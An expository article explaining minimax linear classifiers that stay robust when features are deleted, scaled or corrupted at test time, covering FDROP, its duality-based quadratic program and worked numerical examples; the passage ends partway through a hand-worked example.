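# Minimax classifiers robust to deleted and corrupted features at test time

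## The problem: features that disappear after training

A classifier is a rule that assigns an input to a class, such as an email to spam or legitimate mail, or an image of a handwritten digit to "4" or "9". In supervised machine learning, an algorithm builds the rule from a training set of examples whose classes are already known. Each example is a list of numbers, called features, which might count particular words or record the brightness of particular pixels. Standard methods assume that later inputs will resemble the training examples statistically. Minimax classifiers for feature deletion relax that assumption by allowing later inputs to lack some features, although the training examples are complete. The algorithm chooses the rule that performs best when the missing features are the most damaging ones. "Minimax" is short for minimising the maximum loss.

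Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, built such a classifier on the support vector machine, a standard classification method. Choon Hui Teo and colleagues published a faster and more general version in 2007. Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, instead proposed two algorithms, one based on linear programming and the other on the perceptron, which adjusts its weights one example at a time. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) extended that work in a journal article with the same title.

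The vocabulary of spam changes quickly, partly because spammers react to filters. A word that predicts spam very well in the training set may not appear in later mail at all, and Globerson and Roweis give "hurricane" as an example. Their second case is a camera that feeds a face recognition system. A few pixels fail over time because of hardware or transmission faults, and a classifier that relies heavily on one of them loses much of its accuracy. Dekel and Shamir start with medical diagnosis. The people who assemble the training set take care to run every test on every patient, but in the clinic a test may fail for technical reasons or not be covered by the patient's insurance. Dekel and Shamir also imagine a fingerprint lock that works well for a few days, until someone with greasy fingers leaves a smudge on the scanner.

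When a feature is lost, the system may know that the measurement is missing, or it may receive a random value or a fixed constant in its place. Globerson and Roweis treat deletion as setting the feature to zero. This suits a word count or a dead pixel, but it suits a blood test less obviously, since zero is a neutral value there only if someone has rescaled the measurement to make it one. A diagnosis system also usually knows which tests are missing, while a spam filter cannot tell a removed word from one that was never there. The minimax methods do not use knowledge of which features are missing, and they apply the same fixed rule in every case. Dekel and Shamir also cover corruption, in which another value replaces the true one, as when a contaminated blood sample yields noise.

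### Margins and losses

All of these methods train linear classifiers. A linear classifier has a weight w_j for each of the d features, plus one extra number b, the bias. For an input x it computes the score

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and predicts class +1 if the score is positive and class −1 if it is negative. Write y for the true class, or label, which is also +1 or −1. The margin of an example is the label times the score, y(w·x + b). It is positive when the prediction is right, and a larger margin means a more confident correct prediction. (Writers on support vector machines also use the word for the width of the gap between the two classes, 2/‖w‖, as Santosa (2005) does in *Learning from Data with Uncertainty*. The deletion papers mostly need the per-example number.)

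The score is a sum, so the margin is the bias term y·b plus a contribution y·w_j·x_j from each feature j. Setting x_j to zero removes only that feature's contribution from the margin, and much of the later mathematics depends on this.

Training needs a measure of how bad a margin is. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − margin). It is zero once the margin reaches 1, and below that it rises in a straight line. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the total hinge loss on the training set is never smaller than the number of mistakes. A support vector machine (SVM) is the linear classifier that minimises

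½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)),

where the sum runs over the m training examples, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and the constant C sets how much the losses count against the penalty on large weights.

Suppose a spam filter has three features, each equal to 1 if a word is present and 0 if not. The weights are 2.0 for "prize", 0.6 for "free" and 0.5 for "offer", and the bias is −0.8. A spam email (y = +1) with all three words has a margin of 2.0 + 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 2.3, so its hinge loss is zero. If the spammer drops "prize", the margin falls to 0.3 and the loss rises to 0.7, but the filter still catches the email. If the spammer also drops "free", the margin is −0.3, the loss is 1.3 and the email gets through. With weights of 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0 and the same bias, the intact email still has a margin of 2.3. The margin is then 1.2 without "prize" and 0.2 without "prize" and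 "free", so the filter catches the email both times.

Both filters have zero training loss on the intact email, but the penalty favors the second, since ½‖w‖² is about 1.6 for the second filter and 2.3 for the first. An ordinary SVM therefore has some tendency to spread its weight, and Globerson and Roweis grant that this kind of penalty is a common way to get robustness. They object that it is generic, because it depends only on the weights and not on the examples. Dekel and Shamir point to the extreme case in which one feature equals the label. Training with the SVM's penalty is then likely to put most of the weight on that feature, so deleting it ruins the classifier.

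### The game between learner and adversary

Globerson and Roweis describe training as a game between two players. The learner moves first and fixes w and b. The adversary knows them, knows the label of each example as well, and deletes up to K features from each example so as to make the hinge loss as large as possible, which comes down to removing the features with the largest contributions. The learner therefore has to solve

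minimise over w and b: ½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ (largest hinge loss on example i after the deletions).

The quantity in brackets is the worst-case hinge loss, and Globerson and Roweis call the resulting classifier FDROP. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. The adversary cannot alter the bias. The training data stay complete, and the learner uses the adversary to compute the loss that deletions would cause.

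K, the deletion budget, limits how many features the adversary can delete. Without a limit, the adversary could delete them all, which would reduce every score to b and make the classifier give all inputs the same answer. The theory doesn't determine how large K should be. In a later chapter on FDROP in *Dataset Shift* (2008, edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues), Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis treat K as given in the derivations and choose it in practice by cross-validation, trying several values on data held out from training. Dekel and Shamir assign each feature a value and cap the total value of the deleted features instead of their number.

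This adversary is stronger than most real ones in two ways. It attacks both classes, although the sender of a legitimate email doesn't want it to look like spam. It also chooses which features to delete separately for each example, although a dead pixel affects every image. Globerson and Roweis considered a version in which the adversary deletes the same K features from every example. That version is less pessimistic but seems harder to solve, because one choice affects all m losses and they found no efficient way to compute the worst set. Trying every set works only when there are few of them, and a 28 × 28 pixel digit image with K = 10 has more than 10²².

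Globerson and Roweis plan for the worst K deletions because the designer rarely knows the deletion statistics. A model of how deletions happen, such as one in which each feature disappears at random with some probability, may be wrong and prepare the classifier for the wrong deletions. The worst-case approach needs no such model, because an example's hinge loss under the worst K deletions is an upper bound on its loss under any K or fewer, whether a spammer, a hardware fault or chance picks them.

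The *Dataset Shift* chapter concedes that spammers may not know the details of the filter, in which case they are weaker than the modelled adversary. It argues that the approach is worthwhile even when nobody is attacking, because it stops the classifier from relying on a few features that only looked informative in training. Dekel and colleagues say that the missing tests in the medical case are neither malicious nor purely random, and they expect a classifier that tolerates an adversary to cope with less severe problems.

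That argument is sound, but it gives only an upper limit on the loss. A classifier trained for the worst pattern may be less accurate on the patterns that usually occur, and *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) later reported lower error from training for the average case when the deletions were random. Experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy is lost by training for the worst case.

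### Convexity and duality

The learner's problem has a maximisation inside a minimisation. Such problems can be very hard to solve, but two pieces of standard mathematics make this one manageable.

The first is convexity. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. In one dimension, it looks like a bowl, possibly with flat stretches or corners. Any point on a convex function that is lowest in its own neighbourhood is lowest everywhere. Boyd and Vandenberghe write in *Convex Optimization* that in general one cannot expect to solve an optimisation problem exactly, but that convex problems are the exception, and computers solve them reliably and efficiently. Linear programs, which have a linear objective and linear constraints, are convex problems. So are convex quadratic programs such as the SVM, which have a bowl-shaped quadratic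 objective and linear constraints.

A sum of convex functions is convex, and so is the largest of several convex functions at each point. For any fixed set of deletions, the hinge loss is convex in the weights and bias. The worst-case hinge loss is the largest of these losses over all allowed sets, so both it and the learner's whole objective are convex. The smallest of several convex functions at each point need not be convex. Globerson and Roweis found that a closely related problem, choosing the best K features to keep, is generally hard for this reason, even though its formula looks almost the same.

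Convexity does not remove the maximisation, and writing one constraint for every possible set of deletions would make the program far too long. The second tool, linear programming duality, solves this problem. Suppose we want to maximise 3p + 2q, where p and q are not negative, p + q ≤ 4 and p ≤ 3. The choice p = 3, q = 1 gives 11. Multiplying the first constraint by 2 and the second by 1, then adding them, gives 3p + 2q ≤ 11, which proves that 11 is the maximum. Other multipliers can give valid but looser limits. For example, tripling the first constraint and ignoring the second gives 12. Finding the multipliers that give the lowest limit is itself a linear program, called the dual of the original. The duality theorem says that if the maximisation has a solution, the lowest limit equals the highest achievable value, as it does here.

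Once the adversary's maximisation is written as a linear program, it has an equivalent minimisation over multipliers. The learner is already minimising over w and b, so the two minimisations combine into one, which no longer involves the adversary. Any admissible multipliers, even imperfect ones, give an upper bound on the damage.

### Where the idea came from

Worst-case training was already in use when Globerson and Roweis took it up. In *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (2002), Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues assumed that the designer knows only the mean and covariance of each class, and minimised the largest probability of error over all distributions that fit them. In 2003 El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis turned to uncertainty about individual inputs. As Santosa describes their model, each training point lies somewhere in a box with known sides, and the classifier minimises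 the largest loss possible for points within those boxes. For the hinge loss, this reduces each example's margin by a sum of the absolute weights, each multiplied by how far its feature can move. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) contrasts adversaries who displace a point within a ball or box with the FDROP adversary, who can delete only a limited number of features. The box model lets every feature shift a little at once, whereas deletion removes a few features completely, however large they were, and leaves most unchanged.

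The closest precedent in spirit is the spam game in *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004). The spammer incurs a penalty for changing features of an email, the filter incurs one for each mistake, and each side knows the other's penalties. The game covers more than deletion, since the spammer can add words or swap in synonyms, and it penalizes missed spam and blocked legitimate email differently. On one corpus with 481 spam emails, an ordinary naive Bayes filter (which adds up the evidence of separate words) missed 94 of them in their original form and all 481 once the spammer added well-chosen words, while a filter that anticipated the spammer missed 93. Dalvi and colleagues judged that computing an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, is generally intractable, so they limited the game to one move by each player. Even the spammer's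 best single move against a fixed filter is NP-hard to find, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and they computed it approximately. Globerson and Roweis dropped the general edits and the separate penalties, which left an adversary whose best move takes almost no computation to find.

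## The adversary's best move against a fixed linear classifier

Suppose the learner has fixed w and b, and the adversary can delete K features from a single example. Deleting feature j subtracts its contribution, y·w_j·x_j, from the margin regardless of which other features are deleted, so deleting a set of features subtracts the sum of their contributions. The hinge loss never decreases as the margin falls, so the adversary's best move is to delete the K features with the largest contributions.

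No other set of K features lowers the margin more than the top K. Any other set leaves out a feature from the top K and includes one from outside it. Replacing the included feature with the omitted one lowers the margin further, or leaves it unchanged if their contributions tie, and after at most K such swaps the set is the top K. For a digit image, the adversary can therefore sort 784 numbers and take the first K instead of comparing every possible set.

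Write s for the sum of the K largest contributions. Globerson and Roweis then have a formula for the worst-case hinge loss that no longer mentions sets of features:

[1 − y·w·x + s]₊,

where [z]₊ is short for max(0, z). They leave the bias out of the formula and treat it as the weight of one extra feature, which always equals 1 and which the adversary may not delete. (They also write that deleting the top K "minimized" the loss. This is a slip, since it minimises the margin and maximises the loss.)

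Suppose a classifier has weights w = (3, 2, 1, 1) and no bias, and the example x = (1, 1, 1, −1) has label y = +1. The contributions are 3, 2, 1 and −1, so the intact margin is 5 and the ordinary hinge loss is 0. With K = 2, the adversary deletes the first two features. Their contributions sum to s = 5, so the margin falls to 0 and the worst-case hinge loss is 1. A score of exactly 0 favors neither class, and Dekel and colleagues count it as a mistake.

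The adversary chooses which features to delete based on w, which limits what the learner gains from a large weight. If the first weight rises from 3 to 300, the intact margin rises to 302, but the adversary still deletes the first two features and the margin still falls to 0. The first weight affects the margin after deletion only while it is below 1. In that range, the adversary deletes features 2 and 3 instead, and the remaining margin is the first weight minus 1. Increasing the first weight above 1 doesn't improve the margin after deletion on this example, but it still increases the penalty ½‖w‖².

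Spreading the weight does help. With w = (2, 2, 2, 1), the intact margin is again 5, but two deletions leave a margin of 1 and a worst-case loss of 0. The penalty also drops, from 7.5 to 6.5. The benefit depends on how evenly the contributions are spread on each example, which can differ from how evenly the weights are spread. A heavily weighted word that is absent from an email contributes nothing there, so deleting it doesn't hurt the classifier.

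The top-K rule has a visible effect on images. Globerson and Roweis trained FDROP on pairs of handwritten digits and showed a few examples with the 50 most damaging pixels removed. In the problem of telling fives from threes, a "five" looked as much as possible like a "three" after the deletions. In another example, an "eight" looked like a "five". The adversary uses no information about shapes. It removes the pixels with the largest contributions, which are the bright ones that most strongly support the true digit.

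The top K features may change as w changes, but the worst-case hinge loss stays convex in w. Duality can turn the training problem into a quadratic program.

### Exactly K deletions or at most K

Globerson and Roweis describe an adversary who deletes up to K features, but their formula requires exactly K deletions. The later chapter in the volume edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues keeps that constraint. The difference is usually harmless, but it matters when fewer than K features have a contribution of zero or more, because the adversary must then delete features that were hurting the classifier.

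In the example, deleting the features that contribute 3, 2 and 1 leaves a margin of −1. With K = 4, an adversary who must delete exactly four features also deletes the last one, which contributes −1, so the margin rises to 0 and the worst-case hinge loss is 1. An adversary who may delete at most four stops after three, which keeps the margin at −1 and makes the worst-case hinge loss 2.

If the adversary must delete exactly K features, a larger K can therefore make it weaker. The worst-case loss is then no longer an upper bound on the loss from fewer deletions. At K = 4, for example, the worst-case loss is 1, although deleting three features causes a loss of 2. Counting negative contributions as zero fixes this, so s becomes the sum of the K largest values of max(0, y·w_j·x_j).

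The repair rarely changes anything for word counts and images. Most words are missing from any given email and most pixels of a digit image are blank, so an adversary with leftover deletions can use them on features that are already zero. The repair can matter for dense data. If a patient's record has thirty rescaled measurements and twelve of them point to the wrong diagnosis, the two versions disagree as soon as K exceeds 18. Dekel and colleagues avoid the problem by capping the total value of the deleted features, which lets the adversary stop early.

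### Scaling or replacing features

Deleting a feature means multiplying it by zero. In *Convex Learning with Invariances*, Teo, Globerson and colleagues generalize this to FSCALE, where the adversary picks at most K features and multiplies each by any factor between a lower limit l ≤ 1 and an upper limit u ≥ 1. With l = 0 and u = 1, FSCALE is the "at most K" form of feature deletion.

A feature's contribution to the margin changes in proportion to the factor the adversary multiplies it by, so the best factor is always one of the two limits, l or u. Shrinking a positive contribution c to l·c reduces the margin by (1 − l)·c, and enlarging a negative contribution c to u·c reduces it by (u − 1)·|c|. The adversary's best move is to alter the K features with the largest reductions.

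Teo and colleagues find those features by first sorting the contributions. The best feature to shrink is then at the top of the list and the best one to enlarge is at the bottom, so the algorithm only compares the two ends. It alters whichever feature does more damage, moves that end of the list inward by one place, and repeats this K times. Sorting takes most of the time, and the whole search takes O(d log d) steps, so the work grows only slightly faster than the number of features. One of their spam data sets has 206,908 features, but the sort can skip every word that an email does not contain, because scaling a zero has no effect.

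With factors from 0.5 to 1.5 and K = 2, the adversary in the running example halves the first two features. Their contributions fall to 1.5 and 1, the margin is 2.5, and the hinge loss is still 0. Teo and colleagues used a larger upper limit for FSCALE on their spam data, with factors from 0.5 to 8. With those limits, the adversary first changes feature 4, which an adversary with two deletions would leave alone. Multiplying it by 8 changes its contribution from −1 to −8. The adversary then halves feature 1, and the margin falls to −3.5.

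A stronger adversary can replace a feature's value with any value in a permitted range. If the range is [−1, 1], the worst replacement is −1 when y·w_j is positive and +1 when it is negative. The new contribution is −|w_j| in both cases, so the damage is y·w_j·x_j + |w_j|. The adversary again ranks the features by damage and corrupts the top K. For a range with other endpoints, it chooses the endpoint that gives the lower contribution.

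| Feature | Contribution | Damage if deleted | Damage if scaled by 0.5 to 1.5 | Damage if replaced within [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Margin after the best two changes | 5 if intact | 0 | 2.5 | −5 |

Replacing any of the first three features does twice as much damage as deleting it, because it turns evidence for the right class into equally strong evidence for the wrong one. Replacing feature 4 has no effect, because that feature is already at its worst value.

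The bigger practical difference concerns features that start at zero. Teo and colleagues motivate FSCALE partly by spammers' habit of inserting common words. Scaling can raise the count of a word that the email already contains, but it leaves a count of zero unchanged, so FSCALE does not cover words that are new to the email, while replacement does. Suppose each feature records whether a word is present, with a permitted range from 0 to 1, and "meeting" has a weight of −1.5 because it is typical of legitimate mail. A spammer who adds the word lowers the margin by 1.5, a change that neither deletion nor scaling can reproduce.

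In their 2008 paper, Dekel and colleagues define corruption more mildly. Their adversary chooses which features to corrupt, but the new values are drawn at random from a distribution on [−1, 1] with mean zero. If the adversary picks features 1 and 2 in the example, the margin is 0 on average, the same as after deletion. It reaches −5 only if both random values are −1.

All these rules work because the damage from changing one feature does not depend on the other changes, and every change uses one unit of the budget. If changing some features uses more of the budget than changing others, the most damaging changes may use too much, and choosing the best set that fits the budget calls for the linear program of Dekel and colleagues. If the permitted range has no limits, one replacement can push the margin as low as the adversary likes. *Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for General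 Noise Distribution* (2022) considers sparse attacks of this kind.

An adversary limited by distance can instead move the point a short way in any direction. As *Gaussian Robust Classification* describes, it pushes the point towards the boundary between the classes, at right angles to it. In the example, this changes every feature in proportion to its weight, and the point meets the boundary at (0, 0.33, 0.67, −1.33) after travelling about 1.29. The last coordinate is now outside [−1, 1], which would be impossible for a feature with a fixed range, such as a pixel's brightness. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) gives a method for finding the smallest move that fools a linear classifier while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. That method also relies on sorting and takes O(d log d) steps, but it limits how far the image moves rather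 than how many pixels change.

### Deleting the same features from every example

In what Globerson and Roweis call uniform deletion, the adversary deletes the same K features from all m examples. This version of the game suits faults such as a dead pixel. The learner's problem stays convex for the same reason as in the ordinary game.

The adversary's problem gets much harder because the hinge loss is flat above a margin of 1. If an example's margin stays above 1 after a deletion, that deletion adds no loss, but it may lower the margin enough that the next one does. The value of each deletion therefore depends on the others. If every margin stayed at or below 1 whatever the adversary deleted, the flat part would not matter, and the adversary could add up each feature's contributions to the margins over all examples and delete the K features with the largest totals.

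Ranking words by those totals can mislead, as a small example shows. Seven spam emails contain two words each, every word has weight 1, and there is no bias, so each intact email has a margin of 2. An email that loses one word has a margin of 1 and no loss, while an email that loses both has a margin of 0 and a loss of 1. Four of the emails pair the word A with D, E, F and G in turn. The other three contain the pairs B and C, C and H, and B and H. The adversary may delete three words across all the emails. A has the largest total, 4, followed by B, C and H with 2 each, so ranking by totals selects A and two of the other three. Only one email then loses both words, for a total loss of 1. Deleting B, C and H instead removes both words from three emails, for a total loss of 3.

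Globerson and Roweis tried letting the adversary delete fractions of a feature, which works for the ordinary game. The maximum still occurs at whole deletions, but finding it is no easier, because the adversary is now maximising a convex function. Such a function reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of allowed deletions, and finding the right corner may mean comparing a great many. They therefore found no efficient method, and the later chapter doesn't give one either.

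The seven-email example generalizes to a proof, which the deletion papers do not give, that the adversary's step in uniform deletion is NP-hard even with equal weights and two words per email. Each word becomes a dot, and each email becomes a line joining its two words. The total loss is then the number of lines with both ends in the deleted set. Any graph can arise in this way, so an adversary who could always find the worst K words could also find the K dots with the most lines between them. This is the densest k-subgraph problem. It is NP-hard because a loss of K(K−1)/2 is possible exactly when some K dots are all joined to one another, and deciding whether a graph has such a group is a classic NP-hard problem.

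Settling for a nearly worst set does not avoid this difficulty. *Supermodular Maximization with Cardinality Constraints* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the known results for the graph problem. The best known polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a result only within a factor of roughly the fourth root of the number of dots, and under a common assumption about computation, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant factor. The paper also studies the wider class of problems in which an item adds more value when more of the others are already in the set, a property called supermodularity. A lemma in *A Supermodular Optimization Framework for Leader Selection under Link Noise* (2012) implies that the total hinge loss has this property whenever no contribution is negative. For examples with at most r non-zero features, Chen and colleagues' algorithm guarantees a result within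 a factor that grows like d^((r−1)/2). That factor is already proportional to d with three words per email, so the guarantee is useless for emails of ordinary length.

The reduction shows that computing the adversary's best move is intractable for some weights, but it does not establish whether finding the best w is also intractable. The usual training methods compute the worst case repeatedly for different weights, so they may encounter the intractable ones. Another method might still find the best w, since the worst case could be easier to compute for weights near the optimum than for the hardest weights.

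In practice, the only remaining option is to enumerate the sets of K features. Globerson and Roweis's public spam data set has 57 features, which gives 1,596 sets for K = 2, 29,260 for K = 3 and about 43 billion for K = 10. Each set requires a pass over all the training examples. Globerson and Roweis report that K often had to be around 10 in their experiments, which makes uniform deletion infeasible to compute even on this small data set.

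A designer who expects uniform deletion can still train FDROP. An adversary who chooses deletions separately for each example can always use the best shared set, so FDROP's worst-case loss is at least as high as the worst-case loss under uniform deletion, and may be much higher. In the seven-email case, an adversary with three deletions per email defeats the classifier on all seven emails, while the shared set defeats it on three.

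Orlin, Schulz and Udwani (2015), in *Robust Monotone Submodular Function Maximization*, had more success with shared deletion by changing the problem. Their learner only chooses a limited number of features, without training any weights, and the adversary then removes a few of them. They assume that a feature adds less value the more features the learner already has. For a fixed number of removals and a large enough selection, their algorithm guarantees close to 63% of the best achievable value, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless P = NP. Diminishing returns make this guarantee possible. Against a fixed w, the hinge loss gives the adversary increasing returns, and no comparable guarantee is known.

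## How duality turns the game into a quadratic program

Sorting the contributions gives an example's worst-case hinge loss for a fixed w, but training also has to find the best w. Globerson and Roweis write the adversary's choice as a linear program and combine its dual with the learner's minimisation to get a quadratic program.

### The adversary's choice as a linear program

Take a single example and write c_j = y·w_j·x_j for the contribution of feature j. Let a_j equal 1 if the adversary deletes feature j and 0 if not. The largest total contribution that the adversary can remove is

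s = max Σ_j a_j·c_j, where each a_j is 0 or 1 and Σ_j a_j = K.

A linear program cannot restrict its variables to whole numbers, so Globerson and Roweis let each a_j take any value from 0 to 1. A value of 0.3 means the adversary removes 30% of the feature's contribution. The maximum stays the same, although adding options in this way often raises it.

To see why, suppose the adversary's plan has a fractional a_j. The values add up to the whole number K, so at least one other value must be fractional too. The adversary can shift deletion from the feature with the smaller contribution to the one with the larger contribution until one of the two values reaches 0 or 1. The sum stays at K, the total removed does not fall, and the plan has fewer fractional values. Repeating this leaves only whole deletions, which remove at least as much as the original plan. Geometrically, every corner of the set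 of allowed plans has whole-number coordinates, and a linear function always reaches its maximum over the set at a corner.

### The dual as a threshold

The linear program has one budget constraint and d constraints of the form a_j ≤ 1. Its dual has a multiplier z for the budget and a multiplier v_j for each upper limit:

s = min K·z + Σ_j v_j, where z + v_j ≥ c_j and v_j ≥ 0 for every feature j.

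A short calculation proves that the two values agree. For any allowed deletions and any allowed multipliers,

Σ_j a_j·c_j ≤ Σ_j a_j·(z + v_j) = K·z + Σ_j a_j·v_j ≤ K·z + Σ_j v_j.

The first inequality holds because z + v_j is at least c_j, and the second because a_j is at most 1. The dual therefore never gives less than the true damage. It gives exactly the true damage when z is the K-th largest contribution and v_j is the amount by which c_j exceeds z, or zero if it does not. The K largest contributions then add up to Kz plus the sum of the v_j.

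So z acts as a threshold. In the earlier example, the contributions were 3, 2, 1 and −1, with K = 2. A threshold of 2 leaves an excess of 1 on the first feature, so the total is 2·2 + 1 = 5, which is the damage the adversary does by deleting the first two features. Any threshold from 1 to 2 gives the same total. A threshold of 0 gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and a threshold of 3 leaves no excess and gives 2·3 = 6.

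In this version, the threshold z may be negative because the adversary must delete exactly K features. Allowing the adversary to delete fewer only adds the constraint z ≥ 0. With K = 4 in the same example, z = −1 gives −4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 5, which leaves a margin of 0. The constraint rules out z = −1, and the best remaining choice is z = 0, which gives 6 and a margin of −1. This is the correct margin for an adversary who stops after three deletions.

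### One minimisation instead of two players

Without the dual, the learner's problem contains products of two unknowns, w_j·a_j. Such a product is not jointly convex, because it equals 0 at (w_j, a_j) = (0, 1) and (1, 0) but ¼ at their midpoint, where a convex function could be at most 0. Opposing players also control the two variables, so a solver that minimised over both would return the deletions that suit the learner best.

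The dual solves both problems. The labels and features are known numbers, so the constraint z + v_j ≥ y·w_j·x_j is linear in z, v_j and w_j together. The dual is also a minimisation, like the learner's problem. With one threshold z_i and one set of excesses v_ij for each example i, the whole game becomes

minimise over w, z, v and ξ: ½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ ξ_i

subject to the following constraints for every example i and feature j:

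- ξ_i ≥ 1 − y_i·w·x_i + K·z_i + Σ_j v_ij
- ξ_i ≥ 0
- z_i + v_ij ≥ y_i·w_j·x_ij
- v_ij ≥ 0

This is the FDROP quadratic program. At the optimum, ξ_i equals the worst-case hinge loss of example i. Minimizing the objective rules out overstating the damage where that would raise the loss, so the solver finds a correct threshold along with the weights. When an example's worst-case margin exceeds 1, its loss is zero and the solver may return a loose threshold. This does not affect w, but finding the actual damage on that example requires recomputing it by sorting. Including a bias b only requires subtracting y_i·b from the right-hand side of the first constraint.

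Replacing an inner maximisation by its dual was already a known technique. Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2021), in *Mathematical Foundations of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call it the traditional way to solve robust optimisation problems and cite examples from 1997 onwards.

The same construction works for other adversaries if the damage from changing a feature is the largest of a few linear functions of w. If the adversary can scale a feature by any factor between l and u, the third constraint becomes two. z_i + v_ij must be at least (1 − l) times the feature's contribution and at least (1 − u) times it. If the adversary can replace a feature with any value in [−1, 1], z_i + v_ij must be at least the contribution plus w_j and at least the contribution minus w_j.

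### The size of the program

An SVM has d weights and m losses as variables, m + d in total. FDROP adds m thresholds and md excesses, so its size grows like md. Globerson and Roweis trained on 50 images of each of two digits, with 784 pixels per image. Counting the bias, an SVM for that problem has 885 variables and FDROP has 79,385, about ninety times as many.

Most of the constraints are simple, however. Each constraint on an excess contains only z_i, v_ij and w_j, and no other constraint contains more than about 2d variables. Because of this sparsity, Globerson and Roweis judged the program practical to solve for about a thousand examples with a thousand features each. They solved their own cases with the commercial package CPLEX.

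The later chapter in the volume edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues gives more pessimistic estimates. One step of an interior-point method, a standard type of solver, would need memory on the order of (md)² and running time on the order of (md)³. For the digit problem, a full matrix would have about six billion entries. These estimates appear to ignore sparsity, since the earlier experiments would otherwise have been very hard to run in 2006. Even so, md becomes too large for general-purpose solvers on large collections of text, and the chapter turns to a method that works on w directly.

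Text allows one saving that neither publication mentions. If z_i ≥ 0, a word absent from an email needs no excess variable, because its contribution is zero and so cannot exceed the threshold. The number of excess variables then falls from md to the number of non-zero entries in the data.

### FDROP's own dual

The quadratic program also has a dual, which shows how FDROP builds its weights from the training examples. In an ordinary SVM, the dual has one multiplier α_i per example, between 0 and C, and the weights are w = Σᵢ y_i·α_i·x_i. Examples with a margin above 1 have α_i = 0, so they contribute nothing to the weights.

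To derive FDROP's dual, give a non-negative multiplier to each constraint: α_i for the first in the list, β_i for ξ_i ≥ 0, μ_ij for the constraint that links the threshold to a contribution, and δ_ij for v_ij ≥ 0. Then add to the objective each multiplier times the amount by which its constraint falls short. The resulting function, the Lagrangian, is lowest where its derivatives are zero, which gives one condition for each kind of variable:

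| Variable | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| w_j | w_j = Σᵢ y_i·x_ij·(α_i − μ_ij) | the form of the weights |
| ξ_i | α_i + β_i = C | α_i is at most C |
| v_ij | μ_ij + δ_ij = α_i | μ_ij is at most α_i |
| z_i | Σ_j μ_ij = K·α_i | the μ_ij of one example share K·α_i |

Putting these conditions back into the Lagrangian leaves a maximisation of Σᵢ α_i − ½‖w‖², with w as in the first row. Now write μ_ij = α_i·λ_ij. Each λ_ij lies between 0 and 1, the λ_ij of one example add up to K, and

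w = Σᵢ y_i·α_i·x_i∘(1 − λ_i),

where ∘ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry.

The λ_ij satisfy the same constraints as the relaxed deletion variables a_j. FDROP's weights are therefore a weighted sum of examples that each have deletions totaling K features, while an SVM's weights are a weighted sum of intact examples. Globerson and Roweis write the problem both with λ and with μ. It does not look convex with λ, because it contains the products α_i·λ_ij, but it is clearly convex with μ. Zhen and colleagues show that a similar change of variables makes the corresponding duals of a wide class of robust problems convex.

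This formula for w also shows why the dual does not reduce to inner products between intact examples. That is the obstacle to using kernels to make the classifier non-linear.

Globerson and Roweis remark that the λ_ij can be fractional, so no feature has to disappear completely. The conditions in the table imply that μ_ij and δ_ij are both positive when λ_ij is strictly between 0 and 1. A positive multiplier means that its constraint holds with equality, so v_ij = 0 and the contribution equals the threshold z_i. Features with contributions above the threshold have λ_ij = 1, and those below it have λ_ij = 0, so fractional values occur only among features that tie for the last places in the top K. For a fixed w, the adversary could break such a tie in any way and do the same damage. The dual solution gives the split for which the current w is the learner's best reply.

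The λ_ij can also serve as probabilities. Suppose K = 1 and the adversary deletes one feature from each example, choosing feature j of example i with probability λ_ij. (For larger K, the adversary can always choose K features randomly in a way that deletes each one with the right probability.) If the learner knows these probabilities and minimises the usual penalty plus C times the average hinge loss, linear programming duality implies that FDROP's w is still the best choice. FDROP is thus equivalent to training on random deletions whose probabilities differ from example to example, although the learner has to solve the game to find those probabilities.

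The original problem assumes the deletions that are worst for the learner, yet the dual chooses the λ_ij that make its own objective as good as possible. Beck and Ben-Tal (2009), in *Duality in robust optimization*, proved that this is the general pattern, which they call "primal worst equals dual best". In their example, a manufacturer plans production for the case in which each product uses up the most resources. The resources are then less valuable to the manufacturer, so a merchant who wants to buy them can offer lower prices. In FDROP, the original problem minimizes a cost and the dual maximizes a lower bound on it. Harmful deletions raise that cost, which allows a higher bound.

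Beck and Ben-Tal's theorem applies to constraints that are convex in the decision and concave in the uncertain quantities. The hinge loss is convex in the deletions, so it does not qualify directly. Moving the loss into the variable ξ_i leaves a constraint that is linear, and therefore also concave, in the deletions. Beck and Ben-Tal also stress that each constraint needs its own uncertainty, which excludes the game where the adversary deletes the same features from every example. If each of the m loss constraints in that game has to hold for every possible set of deletions, the adversary can pick a different set for each constraint, which gives FDROP again.

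### An example worked by hand

Suppose the training set has two examples, x = (3, 1, 1, 1) with label +1 and −x with label −1. The adversary may delete one feature, and the learner minimizes ‖w‖² while keeping every margin at 1 or more. By symmetry, the best bias is zero. The features contribute 3w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₄ to the margin on both examples, because the label and the features change sign together.

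An ordinary SVM needs only w·x ≥ 1. The shortest such w points in the direction of x, and dividing x by its squared length, 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, gives

w = x/12 = (1/4, 1/12, 1/12, 1/12).

The features contribute 3/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12, for a total margin of 1. Deleting the first feature removes three quarters of the margin and leaves 0.25, so the worst-case hinge loss is 0.75. The classifier still classifies both examples correctly.

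FDROP's solution is

w = (1/9, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

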